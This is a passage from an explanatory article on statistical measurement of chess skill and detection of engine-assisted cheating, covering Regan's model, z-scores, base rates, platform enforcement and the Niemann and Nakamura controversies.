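The new version predicted very accurately how often players overall chose the best move, the second-best and so on. On 26,450 positions from games between players rated 2040 to 2060, its fit was 5 to 10 times as close as the old model's. But s fell to 0.0083, whereas players at that level normally had values of 0.13 to 0.14, and many individual predictions were absurd. In one well-known opening position, 94 of 911 players had moved a rook to d8. The old model gave that move a probability of 7.5%, and the new one gave it the program's minimum, 0.000001%.

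Regan compares this to timing 200 runners with a box of stopped watches. If the times on the watches happen to have the same spread as the runners' real times, the overall distribution looks perfect even though no watch timed a runner. A good fit to totals is therefore weak evidence that a model's individual probabilities are right.

Fits for individual players were also unstable, and Regan spent more than two years finding a safer version. The program no longer fits h freely to a player's moves. Regan sets the overall influence of early values in advance, and a related parameter that separates tied moves depends on the player's rating. According to the University at Buffalo notes, this version gives an inferior move the highest probability in 10 to 20% of positions and predicts moves 2 to 3 percentage points better overall.

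### How precise an IPR is

World championship matches are a good test of the model because Regan trained it only on tournaments, mostly between weaker players. *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play* (Regan and Biswas) pooled the title matches from 1972 to 2012 and found an IPR of 2728, against an average player rating of 2730. The paper used a slightly different conversion line, but the result shows that the model's average is accurate a little beyond the levels it was trained on.

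Individual results are much less precise. The table gives 95% ranges from Regan and from Regan and Biswas, corrected to be 1.4 times as wide as the model's own ranges.

| Moves | Sample | IPR | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | Mongredien against Morphy, 1859 | 1194 | 302–2086 |
| 249 | Anand, 2012 title match | 2987 | 2795–3180 |
| 688 | Fischer, three matches in 1971 | 2921 | 2763–3079 |
| 1,141 | Karpov, 1978 title match | 2668 | 2551–2785 |
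| 21,397 | All title matches, 1972–2012 | 2728 | 2699–2756 |
| 51,962 | Strongest tournaments, 1996–2012 | 2742 | 2721–2762 |

A player's IPR for a single event is usually uncertain by 150 points or more either way. At Montreal, Karpov's was 2625 ± 155 and Tal's was 2730 ± 185, while the whole tournament's was 2575 ± 50. A career of 700 games with 30 graded moves each would contain about as many moves as all the title matches together, so its error bar should be roughly 30 points. But that IPR would average over decades in which the player's strength changed.

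The choice of engine adds an error that these ranges leave out. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 9+* uses four engine versions and two ways of weighting the moves to compute IPRs for the 2024 Candidates tournaments, which choose challengers for the world titles. For the same moves in the men's games, the eight results ranged from 2660 to 2745.

The men's IPRs averaged 2699 and the women's 2623, a gap of 76 points, but their official ratings were 228 points apart. The women may be underrated, but their opponents may also have set them easier problems in ways the model doesn't capture.

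The scale is less reliable at the ends. Regan reports noise in the fitted parameters below 1250 and above 2575, and the noise at the top is a problem because comparisons of champions depend on that part of the scale. Regan told Krunic (2024), in *Interview with Ken Regan*, that the original data in the middle, between 1600 and 2000, were also "recognizably wonky". Players rated 2000, for example, had an IPR of only 1909.

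The ratings themselves were probably at fault. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), Regan discussed a proposal by FIDE and the statistician Jeff Sonas to overhaul the rating system. In the University at Buffalo notes, the plot of move quality against Elo for 2010 to 2019 has a kink near a rating of 2000, and the correction that FIDE adopted in March 2024 removes it almost exactly. Data from January 2025 also support a straight-line relationship, but according to the notes, only this data set clearly favours it.

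### Whether ratings have inflated

Many chess players believe that ratings have inflated, so that a 2600 player of the 1970s was stronger than a 2600 player today. Regan and colleagues tested this by calibrating the model on games from 2006 to 2009 and computing IPRs for players with the same ratings in earlier years. The comparison is possible because the same engine grades the moves of every period.

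| Elo rating | IPR, 1976–1979 | IPR, 1991–1994 | IPR, 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2647 | 2639 | 2611 |
| 2500 | 2559 | 2482 | 2510 |
| 2400 | 2397 | 2396 | 2422 |
| 2300 | 2277 | 2237 | 2293 |

If ratings had inflated, earlier players would have higher IPRs than later players with the same ratings. In the late 1970s, players rated 2600 and 2500 played 36 and 49 points better than players with the same ratings thirty years later, but those rated 2400 and 2300 played 25 and 16 points worse. The corrected 95% ranges overlap in every row. The data show no general inflation, though inflation of a few dozen points near the top remains possible.

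Regan and colleagues also graded 57,610 tournament games without fitting the model. Among tournaments with the same average rating, the players' average error did not rise between 1971 and 2011, and in tournaments averaging above 2650 it fell after 1990, which suggests slight rating deflation. Better opening preparation could produce the same trend, but the result also held for moves 17 to 32, where preparation matters less.

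Their remaining argument is weaker. They say inflation isn't needed to explain the increase in players rated above about 2200, because the number of these players followed a standard curve for population growth. But a curve with three adjustable constants can fit many kinds of steady growth, including growth partly caused by inflation.

Regan, posting as KWRegan in *"Intrinsic Chess Ratings" by Regan, Haworth*, uses graphs like these to dispute the common claim that ratings have inflated by 100 to 150 points since about 1980. The evidence is strong enough to reject a figure that large. It also means the thirty or more players above 2700 in the 2000s were playing better moves than almost anyone in the 1970s, when only Fischer and Karpov were rated that high.

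### Objections to rating by moves

The model treats moves as independent, but players follow plans. Regan and Haworth concede this and argue that the dependence is local and limited. The factor of 1.4 on the error bars allows for it and has the same effect as counting only about half the moves. Regan and colleagues based that factor on tests with random subsets of the training data. Such tests reveal dependence between moves only if each subset keeps whole games together, so 1.4 may be too small for a player whose errors come in clusters.

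Another objection is that opponents influence which positions a player gets. This is a problem in backgammon too. Madsen (2025) notes in *Confidence intervals for PR* that a player's error rate varies a lot from match to match because the decisions are so different. Regan and Biswas criticise Guid and Bratko's ranking of the champions for comparing average errors from different positions. Fitting s and c and then using a common reference set removes much of the problem, but only to the extent that engine values reflect a position's difficulty.

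Anand and Gelfand, for example, both had IPRs more than 175 points above their ratings in their 2012 title match. Two players are unlikely to play that far above their ratings in the same match, so the positions were probably easier than the model assumed. If the difficulty of the positions often skewed IPRs, both players in a match would tend to be on the same side of their ratings. In the 17 title matches that Regan and Biswas analyzed, this happened 10 times, hardly more than chance would produce.

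An average can also hide large changes in form. Garry Kasparov's IPR for the whole 1984–85 title match against Karpov was 2859. Regan also computed it by stage and got 2487 for games 1 to 9, 3042 for games 10 to 29 and 2863 for games 30 to 48. The corrected ranges for the first two stages don't overlap, so the overall rating of 2859 doesn't describe Kasparov's play in either of them.

The same thing can happen within a game, where a player who alternates brilliant moves with blunders may have the same s and c as a steady player. The error bars don't reflect the difference, because the model computes them from the positions and the fitted parameters alone. The University at Buffalo notes therefore treat them as the uncertainty of the measurement and not of the player's skill. They suggest the bootstrap as one remedy. The analyst draws many random samples from the player's own moves, allowing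 repeats, and measures how much the IPR varies between samples. A few bad blunders will appear several times in some samples and not at all in others, so an erratic player gets a wider range.

### Adding move quality to Elo updates

An IPR is separate from a player's official rating. Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026), in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, propose using move quality to adjust the Elo rating itself. Elo responds slowly when a player improves because it is based only on game results, and they hoped to detect the change sooner from the moves.

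The DD-Elo system is based on the drift-diffusion model from neuroscience, which describes how a brain might add up noisy evidence until it has enough to decide. After each move, DD-Elo compares the centipawn loss with the average for the player's rating. A move no worse than average adds the most evidence that the player is underrated, and the amount shrinks as the loss grows. The opponent's moves count in the opposite direction, and all moves count for less when the players are badly mismatched. Whenever the running total reaches an upper or lower limit, the system records a fixed bonus or penalty.

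After the game, the ordinary Elo update takes place, and DD-Elo then adds a correction:

new correction = λ × old correction + this game's bonuses and penalties

The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so older evidence gradually counts for less. If one game can contribute at most c points (a different c from the one in Regan's model), the correction cannot exceed c/(1 − λ). For example, if λ is 0.9 and each game contributes at most 5 points, DD-Elo would always stay within 50 points of Elo.

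Zhou and colleagues used about 10 million Lichess games from January 2019, left out the fastest kinds, and analysed players with at least 100 games. When a player's smoothed Elo rating was clearly rising or falling, DD-Elo reached new rating levels an average of 0.28 games before Elo did. Its correction was in the right direction 53.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Large corrections were right more often than small ones, so 74% of the total adjustment was in the right direction. The correction had almost no correlation with the next game's rating change (0.002) and very little with changes over several games (about 0.03).

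Zhou and colleagues describe DD-Elo as significantly faster, but a lead of about a quarter of a game has little practical value. The test also treats the trend in Elo as correct, so it can't show whether DD-Elo measures skill better than Elo does. The experiments don't compare DD-Elo with the ordinary formula using a larger K, which would also make ratings move sooner.

The small gain is consistent with how uncertain IPRs are when they are based on few moves. If 133 moves can leave a rating uncertain by almost 900 points, the 30 or so in one game can add little information to the result. DD-Elo also compares each loss with an average for the player's rating, regardless of the position, so a player who gets a difficult game looks overrated. Regan and Haworth's model could supply an expected loss for each position instead, but it needs engine values for all the reasonable moves, which would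 take a lot of computation for millions of games.

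## Testing whether a player had help

The IPR from a single event is too uncertain to prove that a player cheated, so tests for computer help start from the player's official rating and measure how much better the moves are than that rating predicts. This method doesn't require searches or cameras. In the blog post *Littlewood's Law* (Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, 2013), Regan described the aim as finding out whether a player's moves correlate "too closely" with those of strong programs.

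### The z-score step by step

Regan's model uses a player's rating to give every legal move a probability. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) compares this to a die with 1,000 sides. A move with a probability of 0.3 appears on 300 sides, and the model treats an honest player's choice as one roll.

Suppose that the engine's first choice in position t has probability pₜ. The expected number of top-move matches is the sum of these probabilities. Each position also contributes pₜ(1 − pₜ) to the variance, as a toss of a biased coin would. If the player makes M matches, then

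z = (M − Σpₜ) / √(Σpₜ(1 − pₜ))

For example, the model predicts that a player will match the engine on 52% of 300 moves, or 156. The player matches it on 183, or 61%. If the probability of a match is the same in every position, the standard deviation is √(300 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 8.7, and the excess of 27 matches gives a z-score of about 3.1. An honest player would do at least this well about once in 1,100 attempts.

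Real positions vary in difficulty, which changes the z-score. Suppose everybody finds the best move in 60 of the 300 positions. The other 96 expected matches must then come from the remaining 240 positions, at a rate of 40%. The certain matches add no randomness, so the standard deviation falls to 7.6 and the z-score rises to about 3.6, even though the totals are unchanged.

Regan computes three z-scores from each set of games. The Czech Chess Federation's *Fair Play pravidla* (2025) lists them as move-matching, equal-top-value moves and average scaled difference. A player scores high on the last if their moves lose less value than expected. All three scores come from the same moves, and a move that matches the engine's also has no error, so high scores on all three are not independent evidence.

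### Correcting for linked moves

The formula treats every move as a separate toss, but a player's plans link the moves of a game. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) compares this to insuring 100 homes against floods. If the homes are far apart, it is very unlikely that most of them will flood in the same year, but one storm can flood a whole street. The links between chess moves are much weaker than those between neighboring homes, and they fade quickly as the game goes on. Regan allows for them by reducing each z-score by 10 to 15%, which lowers the example from 3.1 to about 2.7. Honest players reach 2.7 about once in 300 attempts, more than three times as often as they reach 3.1.

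Regan chose the size of the reduction by running millions of trials on resampled data, mostly with sets of 4, 9 and 16 games. Some of the trials used what Regan calls "Frankenstein Players", which are apparently composites of different people's games and so would not reveal good form that lasts for a whole tournament.

The reduction is also milder than the factor of 1.4 used for IPRs. Dividing the example's z-score by 1.4 would lower it to 2.2. The two corrections apply to different quantities and need not match, but the choice matters a lot to a player with a borderline score.

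### How narrow the signal is

In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, Regan says the expected match rate with Stockfish 16 rises only from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800. If 20% of positions have an obvious best move, the rate in the other positions rises from almost 25% to just over 50%.

A difference of 22 percentage points over 1,400 rating points is about 1.6 percentage points for every 100 Elo. In a sample of 300 moves, the standard deviation from chance alone is 2.9 percentage points, equivalent to about 180 Elo. The player in the example matched the engine as often as the best players in the world would, but the corrected z-score was only 2.7.

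A player who copied every move from the engine would have a z-score of more than 16 and would be easy to catch. Milder help is much harder to detect. If it made someone play 200 rating points better in every game, their match rate would rise by about 3 percentage points. The analyst would then need about 2,300 moves, or 76 games with 30 graded moves each, for the expected z-score to reach 3 before any reduction. The analyst may be able to detect the improvement in fewer moves by using average error, which varies more with rating.

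The test also depends on an accurate rating. If a junior is 300 points stronger than their official rating indicates, the model predicts about 14 too few matches with the engine's moves over 300 moves. This became a serious problem during the pandemic, when official ratings stood still while children kept improving online. Regan used a growth curve to estimate their current strength.

The table shows how the result of 183 matches in 300 moves changes with the assumptions. The reduction for linked moves is 12.5% where it applies.

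| Assumptions | z-score | Honest players who would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal positions, no reduction | 3.1 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Equal positions, with reduction | 2.7 | 1 in 300 |
| 60 obvious moves, with reduction | 3.1 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Equal positions, player underrated by 300 points, with reduction | 1.3 | 1 in 11 |

### Screening and the full test

FIDE recognises two stages of testing, screening and the full test. Its regulations don't require Regan's formulas for either, but the Czech Chess Federation says his method is the only one FIDE has approved.

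Screening compares how often each player's moves match the engine's, and the player's average centipawn loss, with the averages for players of the same rating. The software converts the result into a Raw Outlier Index (ROI), which is scaled like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A player two standard deviations above expectation therefore has an ROI of 60. Scores from 40 to 60 are normal. Regan labels 65 an amber alert, 70 orange and 75 red. The coin scale is partly a reminder that screening isn't meant for verdicts, which need a z-score from the full test.

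With a fast enough server, officials can have the scores within an hour of the games finishing and use them to decide which boards to watch or to check a complaint. A player who goes over a rival's games with an engine may count a match if the rival's move appears on the screen at any point, even though the engine's top move can change as it searches. The player may also notice one suspicious run of moves and ignore the rest. Screening avoids both problems because it runs the engine the same way every time and by default counts every move from turn 9 to turn 60. Officials may reasonably dismiss a complaint that rests only on an engine comparison if the ROI is below 60.

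The reports also pool the moves of each player's opponents. A player who beats several much higher-rated opponents may have an ordinary ROI and have won because the opponents blundered.

The full test takes hours of computing per game because it models every position the player faced. Regan says it most often shows that the positions were more forcing than usual. Suppose the expected number of matches from screening is 100 in 200 positions and the player makes 121, for an ROI of about 65. If the full test shows that the best moves were unusually easy to see and raises the expected number to 110, the z-score is only about 1.6, even before the reduction for linked moves.

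This happens often because screening doesn't distinguish a player who found hard moves from one whose moves were easy to find. Both get high scores, so an unusually large share of the players it flags had easy positions. The full test removes most of that advantage.

Officials can't run the full test on demand at a tournament, and Regan has resisted allowing this because it could encourage a rush to judgment. Screening was supposed to be widely available. FIDE's *Annex 34* recommended an online screening tool for arbiters and a full test for complaints. It called for both to be peer reviewed and to have a documented error rate. Since 2014, Regan has planned to put the screening software on a server that any registered arbiter can use, but FIDE has not yet committed the resources to maintain one.

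### Sensitivity, soundness and safety

Regan judges a test for cheating by three requirements:

- Sensitivity: when a player's moves really do deviate strongly from what the rating predicts, the test gives a high z-score.
- Soundness: when the test gives a high z-score, the moves really do deviate strongly.
- Safety: when nothing systematic is going on, the z-scores follow the bell curve, or at least produce no more high values than the bell curve would.

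A safe test can still be nearly useless. For example, a program that halved every z-score would flag very few honest players but miss most cheats. A safe test can also produce false positives, at a rate the analyst knows in advance. About 1 honest player in 44 will have a z-score of 2 or more.

Regan can check the test's safety by running the model on many games by players who were presumably honest, and he reports that the z-scores fit the bell curve well. The check is needed because small errors in the probabilities could add up. Regan puts their relative error at about 4% for most rating levels. If every error in the 300-move example went the same way, the expected number of matches would rise from 156 to 162, and the z-score would fall from 3.1 to 2.4 before any reduction.

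Sensitivity is much harder to check because the analyst needs games in which a player is known to have cheated, and few cheaters confess. Regan says he has accepted lower sensitivity and less accurate predictions to keep the model robust and easy to explain. He considers neural networks too brittle for this purpose.

### Models of human and individual play

The only chess information Regan's model uses is the engine's values. Maia, by contrast, is a family of neural networks that researchers trained on millions of Lichess games to predict the move a person would play, which may not be the best one. The original nine versions cover ratings from 1100 to 1900 and correctly predict about half of the moves people make. Because Maia's input includes the board itself, it can learn that a certain kind of retreat is hard for people to see even when the engine gives it a high value.

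An analyst could use a model that predicts human moves at each rating to compare two explanations for a move: the player found it alone, or had help. Suppose that a human with the player's rating would find a quiet defensive move 2% of the time, and that someone with an engine would play it 80% of the time. The move is then 40 times as likely if the player had help. An obvious recapture that humans play 95% of the time and engine users play 99% of the time is almost no evidence either way. The method is weakest in its estimates for engine users, because nobody knows how often a careful cheat follows the engine.

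Researchers have also trained versions of Maia on one person's games, which makes them better at predicting that person's moves. This suggests testing players against their own past instead of against everybody with the same rating. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, turn each game into a path with four coordinates: the time, the difficulty of the position, the quality of the move and the number of engine matches so far. They summarise the path in a set of numbers that preserves the order of events and use them to measure how similar two games are. Old and new games then differ by

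average similarity among the old games + average similarity among the new games − 2 × average similarity between old and new games

The difference between the two groups of games should be close to zero if the player's habits have not changed. To decide whether it is too large, the analyst shuffles the games between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Turk and Polson estimate that a few dozen to a few hundred games are enough to describe a player's style, but their experiments use simulated players.

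A change in style is weaker evidence of cheating than it sounds, because an honest player may fail the test after improving, learning new openings or meeting different opponents. The test also misses players who cheated from the beginning, since they had help in their old games too. It can't be used on new accounts, which have no history to compare, and TarjeiJS reports in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* that nearly 40% of the accounts Chess.com closes are at most two weeks old.

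### Thinking times and clicks

Quick moves tend to be better than slow ones, even among young children. Regan measured an overall IPR of 1525 in the under-8 sections of the 2024 World Cadet Championships. The IPR was 2170 for moves that took at most 30 seconds and 650 for moves that took five to ten minutes.

A player who copies every move from an engine may spend about as long on a simple recapture as on a deep sacrifice. gsychi (2023) argues that testing for such uniform timing rarely flags honest players but misses most cheats. A cheat can also evade the test just by pausing occasionally.

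Online platforms can also record clicks and notice when a player switches to another window. If repeated behaviour of this kind has its own z-score, Regan combines it with the z-score for move quality like this, giving each the same weight:

z = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

Adding two scores of 3.5 and dividing by √2 gives a combined score of 4.95, which would occur by chance about once in 2.7 million attempts. But dividing by √2 assumes that the two scores are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the divisor becomes √3 and the combined score falls to 4.0, which would occur by chance about once in 30,000 attempts. Move quality and timing could easily be related, because a player who gets a series of easy positions will play quickly and well.

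### Classifiers on Lichess

Online platforms have far too many games to run a test that takes hours on each one. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) reports that Lichess adds roughly 100 million games to its public database every month. Platforms instead rely heavily on classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell cheaters from honest players.

Lichess has two cheat-detection systems, Irwin and *Kaladin*, both neural networks with public code. Irwin scores games from data such as the moves and the time spent on them. *Kaladin* uses the site's "insights", which are statistics about a player's games. Human moderators also take part in decisions. Lichess has more than 100 moderators, most of them volunteers. Its *End of Year Update 2025* reports 185,997 complaints of cheating and 191,508 fair-play actions, including those against sandbagging, but gives no error rate.

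Classifiers need correctly labeled examples, which are scarce. If a platform trains a classifier on its own past bans, any innocent player it banned is labeled a cheat, and the classifier may learn to ban similar players.

In a Lichess forum thread, *Analysis of Lichess' cheating detection with Machine Learning (ML)*, one user claimed that this was happening and that 1 to 2% of bans were probably wrong. The user had built a copy of the system from public data and said it agreed with 99.1% of the bans in August 2022. The 1 to 2% were players who scored only slightly above what the user took to be the ban threshold and whose games did not look unusual.

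A Lichess moderator replied that the team strongly disagreed, and questioned the assumptions behind the estimate and the lack of detail. The moderator said that the classifiers mainly inform decisions based on many factors, and that Lichess had taken steps to keep its models from learning their own mistakes, but did not describe those steps. Other users pointed out that the public data leave out clicks and links to earlier accounts, which may have justified some of the doubtful bans. One also doubted the 99.1% figure, because Lichess puts the same mark on accounts for sandbagging and account sharing, which a model of engine use should not predict so well.

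The estimate is therefore one person's claim about cases that looked weak from the outside, and it doesn't establish that any of those players were innocent. Even if it were right, it would be the share of bans that are wrong, not the share of honest players who get banned, which would be much smaller. Lichess has not published the figures needed to check the estimate. The same user suggested getting them by asking volunteers to cheat in certain games, so that the correct labels would be known.

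### Automatic bans and human review on Chess.com

Chess.com also bans most cheats automatically. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, the company's own description, says its system considers more than 100 factors and closes an account when the combination is extremely improbable. In the first three months of 2025, Chess.com analysed about 20 million games a day and closed about 314,000 accounts, about 85% of them without human review. It closed 148,623 accounts in June 2026 alone, according to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). The median closed account has played 52 games, but the system can act after fewer than 10.

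Masters and other titled players get a human review because they can play very strong games without help. *Titled Review Process Explained* describes a committee of eight analysts, each of them a titled player, a statistics expert or both. In the most prominent cases, some members present the best arguments for closing the account and others present the best arguments against. The analysts then vote for "conclusive cheating", "inconclusive" or "no concern". The account stays open unless every analyst votes for conclusive cheating. This rule should reduce false positives, but it also lets a cheater keep the account if a single analyst has doubts.

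Chess.com keeps its detection methods secret because cheats would use the details to evade detection. A Harvard statistician reviewed the algorithms in 2016, and the US Chess Federation endorsed the system in 2020 after its own experts examined it. Grandmasters who have publicly praised the system signed agreements not to reveal how it works.

Outsiders therefore can't measure how many honest players the system bans or how many cheats it misses. They also can't tell whether it treats some groups unfairly, such as juniors who improve quickly. Chess.com reports granting 0.2% of about 28,000 appeals in early 2025, or about 56. This isn't an error rate, because the company judges the appeals itself and most players with closed accounts did not appeal. Lichess's code is public, but its user data and its moderators' reasons are not. Regan's formulas are the easiest to check, because anyone with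 an engine, including a cheat, can recompute a prediction from the published versions.

### Whether players can spot a cheat

Human judgment can also count in official cases. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations 2024* allow a finding of online cheating when the statistics are insufficient but there is other evidence, such as video or a grandmaster's opinion. The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon and his student Jordan von Hippel tested how well players can recognise cheating from the games themselves.

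In *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, von Hippel explains that the researchers first produced games in which they knew who had cheated. Eight players rated 1700 to 2300 played an anonymous online tournament of 56 games. Before each round, the researchers told some of the players that they would be cheats. During the game, the researchers sent those players Stockfish's first choice of move at moments they considered critical. The players could ignore it to avoid suspicion.

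After the tournament, the players could accuse any of their opponents of cheating. They gained a point for each correct accusation and lost one for each false one, while a cheater who was accused lost 1.5 points. Since prize money depended on the total score, an accusation was worth making only if the player was more than 50% sure. PedroPinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that 69% of the accusations were correct. Nearly a third were against honest opponents, even though the players could choose their most convincing cases and had money at stake.

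In the main experiment, an online survey, each participant judged seven of the tournament games, from a set balanced between honest and assisted play. Participants saw the moves, approximate ratings, a graph of the engine's evaluation and the time spent on each move, and could also run an engine. The more than 4,000 people who verified their ratings were right about 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Players with more than ten years of experience reached 58%. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's strongest players, judged three of seven games correctly.

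Von Hippel lists 45 participants who got all seven right. Guessing alone would produce about 31 perfect scores among 4,000 people and 78 among the more than 10,000 who had tried the survey by then, so the list isn't evidence of a group with special talent.

The task was difficult because the participants saw separate games by different people. A z-score would not have helped much, since a few engine moves in one game would hardly affect it. Chess.com's analysts should do better than the people in the survey because they have many games by the same player, along with data on clicks and timing. But nobody outside the company knows how much better, because there are no published tests on games like these.

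In the tournament, the best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made. Neither the number of engine moves the opponent had used nor the difference in ratings made an accusation more likely. Smerdon suspects that players would rather blame a cheat than themselves for a bad game. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to who cheated, even if they are useful for deciding which games to test.

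## False accusations

An honest player has about a 1 in 31,600 chance of getting a z-score of 4 or more. According to Regan, FIDE events with prizes produce nearly 100,000 performances a year, so about three players would reach that score even if nobody cheated.

Those three honest players may be a large or a tiny share of everyone the test flags, depending on what share of players cheat (the base rate). The usual estimate for in-person chess is 1 in 10,000. Regan finds this consistent with experience, though the true rate may be closer to 1 in 5,000. At 1 in 10,000, ten of the 100,000 performances would involve cheating. If the test catches 30% of cheats, it flags three of them along with the three honest players, so about half of the flagged players are innocent. Regan puts the online rate at nearly 2%. At that rate, the test would flag about 600 cheats and the same three honest players.

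The general formula is

share of flagged players who are innocent = (1 − b)α / ((1 − b)α + bs)

where b is the base rate, α is the chance that the test flags an honest player and s is the chance that it flags a cheat. Analysts can calculate α from the bell curve, but b and s are guesses, including the 30% catch rate.

Moving the threshold changes both α and s. Suppose the z-scores of cheats also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a threshold of z = 4 catches 30% of cheats, the average cheat scores about 3.5, which gives the following results.

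| Threshold | Honest players flagged per 100,000 | Cheats caught | Innocent share of those flagged, 1 in 10,000 cheat | Innocent share of those flagged, 2% cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 621 | 84% | 99% | 27% |
| 3 | 135 | 68% | 95% | 9% |
| 4 | 3 | 30% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 6% | 4% | 0.02% |

Under these assumptions, officials who want to be 95% sure that a flagged player cheated need a threshold of about 5 for in-person play and about 3.2 for online play. At the higher threshold, 94% of cheaters are not flagged.

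Even if only a very small share of accused players are innocent, that can still be many people. If 0.5% of the accounts that Chess.com closed in June 2026 belonged to honest players, that would be about 740 people, though the company's actual error rate is unknown.

The figures also depend on the z-scores being accurate. If an analyst did not reduce the scores by 12.5% to account for linked moves, about 23 honest players in 100,000 would pass z = 4, instead of 3.

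### Misreading a rare result

Someone who hears that an honest player would get such a score only once in 31,600 attempts may conclude that the chance the player is honest is 1 in 31,600. This mistake, called the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the chance that an honest player would get the score with the chance that a player who got the score is honest. In the in-person example, the chance that the player is honest is about one half.

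Regan explains this with a medical test that is 99.9% accurate for a cancer that affects 1 person in 10,000. Among 10,000 people, the test finds the one who is ill and wrongly flags about ten others, so a person who tests positive is still probably healthy.

A related mistake is to forget how many players were tested. A z-score of 4 is strong evidence against a player whom officials had picked in advance for another reason. It is much weaker if it is the highest score of the year, because there is a 96% chance that at least one of 100,000 honest players will pass z = 4. This is the look-elsewhere effect. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, officials would need a threshold of about 4.9.

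Real scores may also contain more extremes than the bell curve predicts. In 2023, Regan's screening of published games gave a player rated in the 1400s, who scored only 4 points out of 9, a Raw Outlier Index of 75, five standard deviations above expectation. With 100,000 honest performances a year, the bell curve would produce a score that high about once in 35 years. Regan treats this score as a natural outlier. Because screening doesn't account for easy positions, its scores probably vary more than the bell curve suggests.

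The look-elsewhere effect also applies to a single player's record. Someone who plays 100 honest tournaments has about a 13% chance of at least one z-score above 3, compared with 0.13% for a single tournament chosen in advance. An accuser who can choose where a run of games starts and ends, and whether to count wins, engine matches or centipawn loss, has far more than 100 chances to find an unusual result. Checking a player again after every game causes a similar problem, which an e-process (a running measure of evidence designed for repeated checks) can solve.

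### What a threshold is for

Regan's thresholds range from a z-score of 2.5, the minimum for strong statistical support when there is other evidence, to 5, the level at which officials might reach a verdict from statistics alone. But Haworth and colleagues gave the minimum as 2.75 in 2015. Honest players reach 2.5 in about one in 161 tests and 2.75 in about one in 336, so about twice as many reach the lower threshold.

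A score of 2.5 can be useful despite these false alarms if other evidence has already raised the probability of guilt. Suppose an arbiter finds a phone hidden in a toilet, and the circumstances give a 10% chance that a particular player was using it. In the model behind the table, a cheater is about 135 times as likely as an honest player to exceed 2.5. If the player's score exceeds 2.5, the chance of guilt rises from 10% to 94%. For a player picked at random from an in-person tournament, it would rise from 0.01% to only about 1.3%.

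This works only if the other evidence is independent of the moves. If the arbiter became suspicious because of the player's brilliant moves, the z-score mostly measures the quality of those moves again.

### Honest games that resemble engine play

In *On the Limits of Engine Analysis for Cheating Detection in Chess* (2015), David Barnes and Julio Hernandez-Castro looked for honest games that an investigator might mistake for cheating. They analysed a large collection of games in which they were confident that nobody had used an engine, and examined those closest to engine play. They concluded that there was a serious risk of many false positives and that the moves of a single game are generally unsafe as evidence of cheating.

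Suppose a player matches the engine on 24 of 30 graded moves, or 80%. If the chance of a match is 50% on every move, an honest player matches at least 24 about once in 1,400 games. A month of games on Lichess should therefore include tens of thousands of such games by honest players. If the positions are easy and the chance is 70%, an honest player does it about once in six games.

Barnes and Hernandez-Castro also found that a game has no definitive match rate. The rate varies with search depth, and it can differ between two runs with identical settings if the engine searches on several processor threads, because the threads don't always finish in the same order. An accuser who runs the analysis several times and reports the highest rate is being selective, perhaps without realising it.

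### Hans Niemann

In September 2022 the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, then 19, beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, while playing Black at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. Niemann then admitted to cheating online when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in person. Oxera's *Computer move?* recounts that Carlsen eventually said Niemann had "cheated more – and more recently – than he has publicly admitted".

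The win by itself was weak evidence of cheating. Niemann was rated 2688 and Carlsen 2861, which gives Niemann an expected score of 0.27. If 40% of games between them were draws, Niemann would win about 7%, or one in 14. Carlsen based his suspicion partly on Niemann's manner during the game and his unusually fast rise, neither of which has a known error rate as a sign of cheating.

Chess.com closed Niemann's account and withdrew an invitation to its Global Championship. In its *Hans Report*, published that October, the company said that neither Carlsen nor any other titled player had asked it to do so, although many top players had privately expressed concern. Chess.com concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them for prize money. It called his progress in in-person chess unusual but had no concrete statistical evidence that he had cheated in those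 games.

Regan analysed two years of Niemann's in-person games and also found no evidence of cheating. FIDE's investigation later reached the same conclusion. These results support Niemann, but less strongly than they may seem to, because a player who received help on one or two moves per game would probably look clean. Suppose Niemann's online history raised the chance that he cheated in person to 1%. If a test catches only 30% of cheats, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.7%.

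Critics of Niemann relied on a weaker method. A popular video in September 2022 listed several games in which Niemann's moves had a 100% "engine correlation" in the ChessBase program. The program used analysis that users had uploaded from many engines, and a move could count as a match if any of them had suggested it. Games that attracted more attention had analysis from more engines, which made a match more likely. The video also showed only the most striking games.

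Cheating is also perhaps 200 times as common online as in person, and Chess.com had data on clicks and window switching. The case for online cheating could therefore be strong while the case for cheating in St. Louis remained weak. Many people treated the online cheating as proof of cheating in St. Louis.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million, alleging slander, libel and an unlawful group boycott. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2023 without deciding whether Niemann had cheated. The parties settled that August. Chess.com reinstated Niemann, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in their game.

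### Hikaru Nakamura's winning streak

In 2023 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik questioned a run of 46 online blitz games in which the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points. Kramnik wrote that Nakamura had numerous performances of "EXTREMELY low mathematical probability", which professional mathematicians had put at well below 1%. *Professor Finds Nakamura’s Winning Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It* reports that Kramnik did not explicitly accuse Nakamura of cheating.

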